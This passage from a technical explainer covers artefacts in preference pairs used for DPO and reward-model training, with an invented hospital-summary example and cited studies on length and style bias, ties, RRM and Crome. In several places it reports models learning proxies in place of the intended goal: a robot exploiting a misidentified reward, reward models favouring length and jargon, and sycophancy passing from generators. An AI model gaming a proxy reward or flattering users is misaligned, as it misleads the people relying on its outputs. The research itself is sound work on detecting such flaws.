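Artefacts may not be the only cause. The models already had some safety training, so some of their own answers were probably good refusals. Rejecting a refusal just because the trained model wrote it teaches the model to refuse less. A reward model that compares the answers can sometimes avoid this mistake.

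Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the clue. With Llama 2 7B and pairs whose chosen answers came from the original dataset and rejected answers from the model, 51% of attacks succeeded. The success rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the answers, 60% after they deleted list symbols and stray markers such as "User:", and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes clearly helped. But each removed only one suspected feature, and texts by different writers differ in many ways.

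Answers that differ clearly in quality are also easy to tell apart, so easy separation doesn't prove there is an artefact. Wang and colleagues found that, across their datasets, the safest models were those trained on moderately separable pairs. When a classifier could barely distinguish the two sides, the pairs may have contained too little information about safety.

Ordinary tests would have missed the damage. When the team repeated the comparison with general-purpose prompts, the average over five standard tests changed by at most about two points, whoever wrote the answers. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 47% after training on the original data, but a gain on a truthfulness test offset most of that loss in the average.

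### What a small dataset adds

In a small dataset, features can also predict the label by luck. Imagine 1,000 irrelevant features, such as whether a summary contains the word "however" or has an even number of sentences. Over n pairs, the accuracy of each one varies around 50% with a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 pairs. Most of the features will be close to 50%, but the best of so many will not. For m features, the expected accuracy of the best one is at most

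½ + √(ln m / (2n))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 features and 200 pairs, this gives 0.5 + √(6.9/400), or about 63%. If the features are unrelated to one another and differ in every pair, the best one will typically reach 61% or 62%. The table compares this limit with the hospital's abbreviations:

| Pairs | Best of 1,000 irrelevant features | Abbreviations |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 85% |
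| 3,000 | 53% | 85% |
| 20,000 | 51% | 85% |

Chance correlations shrink as the dataset grows, but correlations caused by the generator's habits do not. Going from 300 real pairs to 3,000 generated ones can therefore replace many weak, accidental correlations with a few strong ones that more data from the same generator won't remove.

Weak clues can still do harm in combination. A model that adds up 1,000 weighted features can almost always find weights that order 200 pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random. With random labels, it would do no better than guessing on new pairs. Such weights are unlikely to exist for 20,000 randomly labelled pairs.

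Small edits make it less likely that an irrelevant feature will predict the preferred answer by chance. If the two answers differ in a feature in only 10 of 200 pairs, that feature can identify the preferred answer at most 52.5% of the time on average, because the other 190 pairs are ties and can only be guessed. Small edits don't protect against features that the generator changes every time it makes an edit.

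Testing on new pairs from the same source exposes a feature that matched the training labels by chance, because its accuracy falls to about 50%. The test doesn't detect a generator's habit, which is equally common in the new pairs. High accuracy on such pairs can be misleading, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between robot movements. In one task, a robot had to feed a patient with a spoon. The reward model ordered 97.6% of new pairs correctly, but a robot trained to maximise its scores fed the patient successfully only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true objective.

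Nearly all the movements in the data approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model had learned to score how far back the spoon was instead of how close it was to the mouth. The robot trained on those scores moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head.

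## Testing a set of pairs for artefacts

Before training, a team can test for artefacts by checking whether anything other than quality separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. After a short trial run, it can check whether the model relies on any such difference. The team needs both checks because a model may not use a difference that is present in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found ten surface patterns that predicted the labels in a large language-understanding dataset. BERT, an older small model, relied on nine of them, and the related RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model used one of the patterns, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten.

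The table lists the tests in the order a team would run them:

| Test | What it needs | Warning sign | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single features | A script | A feature well above 50% | Clues that nobody listed |
| Classifier on style features alone | 10 to 20 countable features | Accuracy close to that of a model with the full text | Whether the trained model will use the clue |
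| Classifier on the answers without the prompt | A small text classifier | High accuracy that remains when the error is hidden | Clues that depend on the prompt |
| Answers that differ in one feature | A trained model and edited answers | A preference that people don't share | Clues that nobody suspected |
| Pairs from an unseen generator | A second generator | A large fall in accuracy | Habits that both generators have |
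| Real errors in equal style | Expert corrections | Accuracy near 50% | Which clue is to blame |
| Reward accuracy beside task performance | Training records and graded new outputs | Only the first one rises | The reason |

### Counting single features

A script computes the single-feature accuracy of each feature on a list. The list can start with the numbers of words, sentences, bullet points, headings, digits and abbreviations, and the first few words of each answer. The team should run the script separately on every batch, error type and ward, because opposite patterns in different groups can cancel out when the results are pooled. With 20 irrelevant features and 1,000 independent pairs, the highest accuracy expected by chance is no more than about 54% on average, so anything much higher is worth investigating.

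A rule based only on length can outperform a trained model. *RXSynth* (Eslamloo and Roy, 2026) trained two small models on machine-written pairs of faulty and repaired Java code, then tested them on real pairs. The models identified the faulty version 70.4% and 74.8% of the time. Always treating the longer version as the repaired one was right 84.7% of the time, because repairs usually add a check. On the 36 real pairs where the repair added no length, both trained models fell to about chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94%. Those pairs therefore contained enough information to find the fault, but the small models hadn't learned to use it.

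A language model can help find features that the team hasn't thought of. In Ravuru and Srivastava's proposed method, a model reads examples without their labels, suggests surface patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false. Patterns that predict the label in one part of the data are kept only if they also predict it in another part. This method found length and formatting clues in several subsets of RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed this check. That could mean the subset has no surface clues, or only clues that such programs can't express.

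### Combining style features

Several weak clues can add up to a strong one, so the team next trains a classifier on all the style features together:

P(y₁ is chosen) = σ( w · [f(y₁) − f(y₂)] )

Here f(y) is the list of feature values for answer y, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score based only on style. Because it uses differences, swapping the two answers reverses the prediction. Classifiers that read both texts in sequence don't guarantee this. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained with the answers in a single order scored 79.7 out of 100 in one order and 30.9 in the other.

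Yang and colleagues ran a style-only test on a dataset in which people choose the better of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. Their simple classifier used 18 features, all based on the descriptions' lengths and the names of the models that wrote them. It scored 65.8, about the same as a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that was given the text, video and sound (66.8). Fine-tuned models weren't told which model wrote each description, but they could infer it from the text, as another classifier did 99.5% of the time. When a style-only classifier does as well as a full model, the full model's score is not evidence that it used the content.

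Formatting alone perfectly distinguished the two responses in some of Curci and colleagues' two-model pairs. An accuracy near 50% does not rule out other artefacts, because the classifier can combine only the features on the team's list.

### Leaving out the prompt

A broader test is to give a classifier the full text of both answers but not the prompt. If judging an answer requires comparing it with a patient's notes, a classifier without the notes should do little better than chance.

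The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a popular dataset, crowd workers read image captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Workers had often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" in contradictions, and neutral hypotheses tended to be long. Some habits probably came from the instructions. Their example of an implied sentence contained "animals" and "outdoors", and both words became typical of that label.

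The same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tried this on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier did better than always predicting the most common label on six of them. On one, it also beat the best published system, which was given both sentences.

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers that did not see the premise reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. The models date from 2023, but a generator that writes thousands of errors from one prompt can still repeat itself in this way.

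For preference pairs, the team can use the formula above with word counts as the features, or fine-tune a small language model to score each answer without the prompt.

### Keeping each patient's pairs together

These classifiers need testing on pairs they haven't trained on. In five-part cross-validation, for example, the team divides the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. All pairs from the same patient must go in the same part. Suppose ten pairs come from one corrected summary and four of them leave out the same penicillin allergy. If those four are split between the training and test parts, the classifier can learn that "penicillin" marks the chosen answer, which is a fact about one patient rather than an artefact of the generator.

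Using examples derived from the same bug in both training and test sets can raise a classifier's score substantially. Eslamloo and Roy trained classifiers to recognise faulty code without the repaired version beside it. AUROC was about 55% to 64% when no training example derived from a bug in the test set, and rose to 83% for one classifier when they allowed such overlap.

Grouping also affects the standard error. If 1,000 pairs come from 300 patients, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 to about 3 percentage points, depending on how similar each patient's pairs are.

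### Interpreting high and low scores

High accuracy without the prompt doesn't prove there is an artefact, because some real errors are visible in the answer itself. For example, a summary may give an impossible dose or contradict its own first line. Poliak and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge of the world, which may be a legitimate basis for a prediction, from statistical quirks of the dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label because they express the opinion that the label describes. Such patterns passed all their statistical checks, but when they edited reviews to remove a pattern while keeping the opinion, BERT's predictions barely changed.

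The team can separate the two explanations by hiding the error. It replaces the altered dose with a blank in both summaries, or deletes the omitted fact from the chosen one, and then retrains the classifier. Any remaining accuracy must come from something other than the error. The team can also check which words the classifier weights most heavily, and ask clinicians to pick the better summary without seeing the notes and explain how they could tell.

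*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) applied the first two checks to records of AI agents in which researchers had injected an error at one step. For an agent that plays text games, a classifier that scored each step separately identified the faulty step in all 311 records. Its accuracy fell to 21% without the agent's written reasoning, so the clue was in that text. The classifier's heaviest weights were on words such as "already", "so" and "now", which describe no particular mistake.

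Low accuracy doesn't show that the pairs are clean either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this by hiding one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the combination revealed the label, so a classifier given one sentence could do no better than chance, while one given both could be perfect. The problem was milder in real data, where adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. A test without the notes could miss the hospital's bullet points in the same way, because they mark the chosen summary in surgery and the rejected one in general medicine. Adding the ward to the style features would expose this pattern.

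### Changing one feature at a time

After a trial run, the most direct test is to compare the trained model's scores for two answers that differ only in the suspected feature. A reward model outputs the score directly, and for a model trained with DPO, the score is the log-probability ratio.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the most thorough study of this kind, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features with 100 questions each. The questions for length, list structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, and for vagueness, they used mostly human-written questions about language research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature. The two rewrites formed the pair.

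Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured skew and miscalibration in four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Skew is how often a model prefers the answer with the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority's.

The reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They scored the answer with jargon higher 47.5% of the time, which is close to an even split but well above the 20.9% for people. A team therefore needs human judgments on the same pairs to know how often a model should favor each feature. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human judgments, since individual raters agreed with the majority only 72% to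 86% of the time, depending on the feature.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that these preferences come from the imbalances they found in the reward models' training data. The evidence is correlational, and the annotators' slight preference for jargon seems too weak to cause such a large mismatch. Some of the models' preferences may come from earlier training.

The repair used pairs in which neither answer had the feature. GPT-4o added it to the rejected answer, and the reward models then trained on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. The results by feature are less even:

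| Feature | Change in skew, in points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

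Results clearly improved on both measures only for vagueness and jargon. Before the training, the reward models already scored lists about as favourably as people did, and flattery slightly less favourably, so training against these features moved the models' scores away from human preferences. This is a good reason to run the test before attempting a repair.

Sometimes the clue is positional rather than stylistic. In the game records that Xu and Gao studied, injecting the error made the agent's written reasoning stop right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 cases. They fine-tuned two small models to find the faulty step, and both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. They then filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, without moving the error. The 1.5B model's score fell by 98 to 99 points and the 8B model's by 31 to 36. Before fine-tuning, the same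 change lowered the 8B model's score by only 4.5 points, so the added text itself didn't make the task much harder. The team should include a similar comparison with the model before fine-tuning, because any edit can make a task harder.

### New generators and real errors

Testing on pairs from a second generator shows how much of the model's accuracy depends on patterns specific to the first. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, a classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences was right 96% of the time on new sentences by GPT-4, but 73% on Llama's, 68% on Mistral's and 65% on people's. But a classifier trained on human sentences did better on GPT-4's (88%) than on new human ones (72%), because the same patterns were stronger in GPT-4's sentences. Good results on a second generator may therefore mean only that the two generators share patterns, so the team should choose one from a different model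 family. The second generator should also come from a different family than the model being trained, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text by the model they were built from.

Real errors are the more important test. To make each pair, the hospital copies a draft and corrects one fact, leaving the rest of the wording alone. It can't use the clinicians' corrected versions because they also differ from the drafts in style. For an omission, it adds the missing fact to one copy of the draft and an unimportant detail of similar length to the other.

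Results on injected and natural errors can differ sharply. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier that used only the words of the current step. The classifier was right on 65.7% of 108 injected errors and GPT-4.1 on 48.1%, but on 55 natural errors the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 54.5%. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, since all the programming errors were injected and most of the natural errors came from other work.

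If there are too few real errors, the team can test the model on pairs where the suspected clue points to the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues did this with 552 pairs in which people had preferred the description by the writer who was usually less popular. The fine-tuned models chose the more popular writer's description in 63% to 80% of them.

The last test uses records that training produces anyway. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts ties as half when it measures reward accuracy on new pairs. A DPO run therefore starts at exactly 50%, because every log-probability ratio is zero and every pair is a tie. If accuracy then climbs above 90% while the model's own summaries contain as many errors as before, the model has probably learned something other than the intended distinction. The same pattern would appear if the model had learned to reject errors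 that it never makes, so the team needs the other tests to find the cause.

### The hospital tests two batches

In the invented example, the team has two batches of 1,000 pairs, both made from its 300 corrected summaries. For the first, a program changed a number, a time or a negation in place. For the second, a language model rewrote each summary without one important fact. The team runs four short trials per batch, each leaving out a different quarter of the patients, so that it can test on all 84 real errors of the first kind and all 80 real omissions. The 100 test records remain untouched. All the figures are invented:

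| Test | Changed facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| The longer summary is the chosen one | 50% | 56% |
| The summary with more abbreviations is the chosen one | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy of all style features together | 51% | 90% |
| Accuracy without the notes | 72% | 93% |
| Accuracy without the notes, error hidden | 51% | 90% |
| Trained model prefers abbreviations to the same text spelled out | 52% | 91% |
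| Trained model's accuracy on new pairs, same generator | 88% | 97% |
| Trained model's accuracy on new pairs, second generator | 83% | 61% |
| Trained model's accuracy on real errors in equal style | 73% (61 of 84) | 53% (42 of 80) |

The classifier's 72% accuracy on changed facts comes from detecting the factual errors, not an artefact. Its accuracy falls to chance when the team hides the altered words. Clinicians who read 50 of these pairs without the notes picked the right summary in 37, usually because the other one contained an implausible dose. The inserted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own, which would make them less realistic but would not be an artefact. The model still does reasonably well on real errors.

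Checking length alone would have missed the problem with the omission pairs. Leaving out a fact shortens a summary, but the language model also spelled out abbreviations, which lengthened it by nearly the same amount. The other tests all indicate a style artefact. The style clue remains when the error is hidden, the trained model prefers abbreviations even when nothing else differs, and its accuracy drops by 36 points with a different generator. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on real omissions runs from about 42% to 63%, which includes chance, so the model may have learned nothing about them. Clinicians also read 60 new drafts from before the trial and 60 from after it, and found 16 omissions in the first set and 15 in the second.

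The team keeps the pairs with changed facts and rebuilds the pairs with omissions by deleting each fact from the clinicians' text instead of having a model rewrite the whole summary. The new pairs have to go through the same tests, starting with length, because without the spelled-out abbreviations every rejected summary will be shorter than the chosen one.

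## Building and training on pairs so that artefacts carry no information

In the hospital's rebuilt omission pairs, the longer summary is always the chosen one. The team can remove such a clue when it builds the pairs or try to weaken it during training. The table lists five ways to build better pairs. The figures are invented, and each row starts from a batch with the problem in question:

| Step | Feature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Real signal it may remove |
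|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit both summaries | Leftover one-sentence paragraph | 65% | 50% | The value of the detail cut from the chosen summary |
| Match lengths | Longer summary | 100% | 50% | Complete summaries often need more words |
| Put both through one rewriter | Abbreviations | 85% | 51% | Facts that the rewriter changes |
| Balance the generators | Typical opening phrase | 90% | 50% | Real differences in quality between generators |
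| Add one tie per pair | Abbreviations | 85% | 68% | Style differences that matter clinically |

### Editing both answers

Suppose a corrected summary mentions a penicillin allergy and also that the patient slept well on the second night. The team makes the rejected summary by deleting the allergy from one copy, and the chosen summary by deleting the remark about sleep from another. Deletions sometimes leave a trace, such as a paragraph with only one sentence. Suppose 30% of edited summaries have this trace and no unedited ones do. If only the rejected summary is edited, a model that uses the trace to identify it, and guesses at random when there is no trace, will be right for ½ + ½ × 0.30, or 65%, of pairs. If both are edited, it will be right for 50%, even if nobody has noticed the trace.

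The closest evidence comes from models that match images with captions. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) reports that a model trained only on harmful caption edits learns to treat every edited caption as wrong, while one trained only on harmless edits learns to treat every edited caption as correct. Both kinds are necessary, and their ratio needs tuning. No comparable experiment on preference pairs for text is available.

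The chosen summary now also omits a detail, so the label is right only if the allergy matters more than the detail about sleep. It clearly does here, but Lin and colleagues found that clinicians often disagree about which omissions matter, so the team should cut only plainly trivial details from the chosen summaries.

### Matching lengths

If the two deleted passages are equally long, the summaries in every pair have the same length, so guessing the chosen summary from length is right 50% of the time. Among pairs that can't be matched exactly, the chosen summary should be longer in half and shorter in the other half.

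The sizes of the differences also matter. Suppose the chosen summary is ten words longer in half the pairs and one word shorter in the rest. Picking the longer summary is right 50% of the time, but a model that adds 0.28 to the margin for each extra word can still lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.45, because the loss falls more on the pairs with the large difference than it rises on the others. The team should also check that the average difference is close to zero.

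Matching the lengths of the two summaries can introduce another artefact. The chosen summary includes a fact that the rejected one omits, so the rejected one must contain about as many extra words of something else. If these words are always a trivial detail, the model can learn to avoid trivial details instead of learning to include important facts. Varying the extra material, for example by using a wordier sentence in some pairs and a repeated statement in others, makes this rule harder to learn.

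Making rejected answers through small edits to the chosen ones keeps most length differences small. In *VaPR* (2025), a dataset for models that work with images and text, rejected answers made by targeted editing stayed close to the chosen ones in length and style, even for answers of more than 100 tokens, where other methods produced larger differences.

### Rewriting both answers

A language model that spells out abbreviations does little harm if it does so in both summaries. The team can first delete the fact from one version, then give both versions to the same model with the same instruction. If 22% of chosen and 20% of rejected summaries still contain abbreviations afterwards, guessing which summary was chosen from abbreviations alone is 51% accurate. The model should not see the patient's notes, because it might restore the missing fact.

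The rewriter can also introduce a wrong dose into the chosen summary, so clinicians have to recheck a text that was correct before rewriting. If different authors wrote the two originals, rewriting doesn't completely hide the difference in authorship, as Sun and colleagues found with paraphrased texts. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same style. Judges then favoured their own answers less, but the preference did not disappear, possibly because the content also differed. The hospital's two versions come from one clinician's text, so they should retain fewer traces of different authorship.

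### Balancing the generators

Suppose one generator opens 80% of its summaries with "This is a summary of" and another never does. If the first writes every rejected summary and the second every chosen one, using the phrase to tell rejected summaries from chosen ones is 90% accurate. If each generator writes half of the chosen and half of the rejected summaries, the phrase appears in 40% of both groups and the accuracy is 50%. The generators must be balanced in this way within each ward as well as overall.

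Real datasets are often far from balanced. Experts wrote the chosen answer in 91% of the 5,386 pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026). If models wrote all the rejected answers, a writing habit that every expert had and no model had would predict the label with about 95% accuracy.

Besides style, generators can pass on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 15 models trained with DPO on answers from different pairs of generators. The ratio between the two generators' rates of sycophancy strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. Balancing would bring that ratio to 1. The partial improvement that Curci and colleagues got from nine generators also supports balancing.

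Balancing pairs with injected errors doesn't reduce label quality, because the team decides which summary is worse. With sampled drafts, balancing can discard many pairs and make the remaining labels less accurate. Suppose a judge that is wrong 20% of the time prefers the first model's draft in 700 of 1,000 pairs. To balance the writers, the team keeps the 300 pairs that the second model won and a random 300 of the others. But the first model's draft was really better in about 833 of the original pairs, so about 167 of the second model's 300 wins are mistakes. After balancing, authorship no longer predicts the label, but the team has lost 400 pairs and the share of wrong labels has risen from 20% to about 30%.

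### Adding ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in style, such as one summary with abbreviations and the same summary with them spelled out. DPO has no label for a tie, so the team picks the "winner" at random or includes the pair in both orders. With both orders, the average loss is

L = −½ × [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]

where m is the DPO margin between the two answers. The loss is lowest when m is 0, so training pushes the model to score both styles equally.

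Adding ties weakens an artefact overall but leaves it in the other pairs. If abbreviations predict the label with 85% accuracy in 1,000 pairs, adding 1,000 ties lowers the overall accuracy to 67.5%. The effect on what the model learns can be larger. In the earlier example, where 72% of pairs had abbreviations only in the chosen summary and 2% only in the rejected one, the loss was lowest when abbreviations added 3.6 to the margin. With one tie per pair, this value falls to log(1,220/520), or 0.85. With three ties per pair, it falls to 0.38.

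Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that training on ties reduces reliance on artefacts. DPO can learn an artefact because it is more common in chosen answers, or because it varies with real quality. The second can happen even when the artefact is balanced on average, for example if larger omissions go with larger differences in length. In a tie, both answers are equally good and the winner is random, so neither connection is present.

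A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already scores both answers equally. The follow-up by Moya and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore trains a trial model on the ordinary pairs, measures the margin this model gives each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins, positive or negative. A new model then trains on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

They tested this with DPO on Llama 3.2 1B. In one task, the model recommended one of two hotels, and price, distance and star rating determined which was better. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, pointed to the better hotel in training and to the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, where the artefact was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. A small team could make hundreds of ties, but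 in these tasks the artefacts were planted, and a program could make ties that were almost certainly equal in quality.

The hospital would have to decide what counts as equal. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or morphine sulfate, so a tie between the abbreviation and the full term could teach the model to ignore a dangerous ambiguity. An online discussion of the original paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, makes the general point that a tie can be no better than the judgment used to declare it.

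Adding ties to ordinary DPO can also lower task performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, saw this in translation and summarisation, and avoided it with two DPO variants that give ties their own probability. They wanted to use tied judgments that developers normally throw away, not to remove a known artefact. The repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues puts the feature on the rejected side, which is a stronger correction than a tie but can push the model too far the other way.

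### RRM: answers from other prompts

Length matching and ties about abbreviations require someone to identify the artefact first, but editing or rewriting both answers and balancing the generators do not, because they treat both sides of a pair alike. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) get a similar effect from existing pairs by mixing answers across prompts to train a robust reward model (RRM).

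A preference may depend on how well an answer fits its prompt or on artefacts visible in the answers alone. If the two always occur together, ordinary pairs can't show which one caused the label. Putting the same answers under a different prompt separates them, because the artefacts remain but the fit to the prompt is lost. If only fit matters, neither answer should be preferred under the new prompt.

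The recombination has four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset twice and line up the copies, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four from two other prompts.
2. Form all 15 possible pairs of these six answers under the prompt. One of them is the original pair.
3. In the eight pairs with one of the prompt's own answers and one from elsewhere, mark the prompt's own answer as chosen.
4. Mark the six pairs in which both answers come from elsewhere as ties.

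Every answer now appears on both sides. For the hospital's abbreviations, which are in 90% of chosen and 20% of rejected summaries, the result is:

| Pairs for each patient | Number | Abbreviations in chosen | Abbreviations in rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| Own summary over another patient's | 8 | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Two other patients' summaries (tie) | 6 | – | – | 50% |
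| All | 15 | – | – | 52% |

The same arithmetic applies to any feature of the answers, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added more, but many of the new pairs were too easy. To filter them, they trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie), which brought the total to 2.4 million.

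To test the method on a known artefact, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers and trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the result. If the phrase appears nowhere else, a rule that prefers answers with the phrase and otherwise guesses would be right 55% of the time on the original pairs and 50.3% across all 15 combinations. They then had Gemma 2 9B write 8 or 64 answers to each new prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of these answers at random, and let each reward model pick the best. When 5% of answers have the phrase, a reward model that ignored it would pick one of them 5% of the time. A model that always preferred the phrase would do so 34% of the time with 8 answers and 96% with 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The result was similar when they added bold text and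 an emoji instead.

RRM also raised the accuracy of reward models based on Gemma 2 9B on RewardBench, a standard test, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to label answers for DPO. The language model trained with RRM's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model's labels, and its answers were 29% shorter. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3%, so much of RRM's gain may have come from controlling length.

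The method suits the hospital less well because in four of the eight pairs in step 3, the chosen text is the patient's own faulty summary, so a wrong dose would count as the better answer. Liu and colleagues warn of a similar problem with unsafe answers. However, these four pairs also balance the artefact. If the team dropped them, abbreviations would appear in 90% of the chosen summaries and 55% of the rejected ones in the remaining pairs, and the accuracy of guessing the chosen summary from abbreviations alone would rise from 50% to 68%.

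A summary of the wrong patient's stay is also easy to recognise, so a model could learn to ignore abbreviations only when a summary belongs to someone else, and still rely on them when both summaries describe the right patient. Liu and colleagues tested the recombined pairs only on reward models with a very large dataset, so using them directly for DPO on 300 patients would be experimental.

### Crome: changing one quality at a time

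Most of RRM's new pairs contrast a relevant answer with an irrelevant one, which teaches little about small errors. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Crome. A language model lists five qualities that should determine the preference, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse in one quality at a time, and each rewrite forms a pair with its original.

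Rewriting an answer to improve one quality also changes others. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, places them under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The extra length is still there, but the clarity no longer helps to answer the question, so the model learns not to reward length by itself, even if nobody has identified length as the problem.

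Srivastava and colleagues started from about 60,000 pairs and ended with about 3.5 times as many. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of reward models based on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly. The last test, reWordBench, makes changes such as paraphrases and typing errors that should not affect the preference:

| Reward model | New pairs from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
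|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome was slightly worse than the others on new pairs from the training source, so a team that checked only those pairs would have missed its advantage. Part of the gain depended on which model did the rewriting. With Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, still ahead of RRM.

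Adding any of the types of tie that Srivastava and colleagues tried gave better results than the rewritten pairs alone. Ties that placed answers under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. Srivastava and colleagues caution that rewriting can accidentally change content, and that robustness to entirely new kinds of artefact remains an open question.

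The hospital's injected errors already resemble Crome's worsened answers, except that they are based on an error catalogue instead of the five qualities, so the main addition would be the ties. The evidence for Crome, like that for RRM, comes only from reward models trained on large datasets. Srivastava and colleagues used their reward models to select the best of several answers, not to train a language model with DPO.

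### Changing the loss to counter length bias

DPO can exaggerate a small difference in length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. The chosen answers were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones on average, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long. Park and colleagues added a length term to the loss:

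L = −log σ( β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] + α × (|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

Here r is the log-probability ratio, |y| is the number of tokens in answer y, and α sets the strength of the correction. The new term changes each pair's weight. With α at 0.05 and a difference of 20 tokens, the term is 1 or −1, depending on which answer is longer. Before the first training step, a pair therefore has a weight of 0.27 if its chosen answer is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter, instead of 0.50 in both cases.

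With this loss, answers stayed much closer to their length before DPO. Win rates judged by GPT-4 were close to 20% better in dialogue and 15% better on summaries than those of ordinary DPO runs with answers of the same length. Length explained little of the variation in the trained models' scores on the training data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation for answers the models had newly written. The hospital should therefore check new drafts, as well as its pairs, for length bias.

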